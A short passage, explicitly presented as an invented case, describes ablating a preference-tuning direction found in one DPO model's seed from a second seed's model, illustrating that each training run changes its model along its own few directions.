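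Finally, the researcher removes the plane found in the first seed's model from a DPO model trained with a second seed. The second model's score falls only from 70% to 69%. Each model has its own plane, and removing that plane has a large effect on that model. In this invented case, preference tuning changes the model along only a few directions in each run, but those directions differ between runs.
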